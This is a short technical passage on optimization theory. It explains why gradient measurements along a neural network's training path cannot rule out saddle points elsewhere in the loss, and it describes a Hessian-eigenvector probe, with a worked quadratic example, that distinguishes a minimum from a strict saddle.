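Measurements along a path are compatible with very different losses elsewhere. For example, ½x² − ½y² has the same values and gradients on the x-axis as ½x² + ½y², whose only stationary point is a minimum. In *Gradient Descent Is Optimal Under Lower Restricted Secant Inequality*, Guille-Escuret, Goujaud and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind for functions that have a convex set of minima, satisfy the restricted secant inequality, and have a gradient at w that is never longer than a fixed multiple of the distance from w to that set.

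The theorem applies to any finite list of distinct points, each with a gradient, and a convex set chosen to serve as the minima. If each point satisfies the two inequalities by itself, some function in this class has exactly those gradients at those points. The construction starts with a quadratic bowl and changes it only inside a tiny ball around each point to produce the required gradient there.

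Researchers checked the inequalities on a ResNet-18 run on CIFAR-10 and concluded that the convergence guarantees for the class of functions satisfying them apply to the run. The guarantees do apply in the sense that some function in the class would have produced the same gradients at the same points. But the network's actual loss need not be that function. It may have saddles between the measured points or right next to the last one, and the theorem does not rule them out.

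Measurements away from the training path can distinguish a minimum from a strict saddle. One can move a short distance s from the final weights z, along the eigenvector with the lowest Hessian eigenvalue λ, to a point w and compute ∇L(w) · (w − z). If z is a stationary point, the result is about λs², so a negative value means z is a strict saddle. For ½x² − ½y², moving from the origin to (0, 0.1) gives −0.01, and the cosine between ∇L(w) and w − z is −1, although it is 1 at every point before the origin on a training path along the x-axis.
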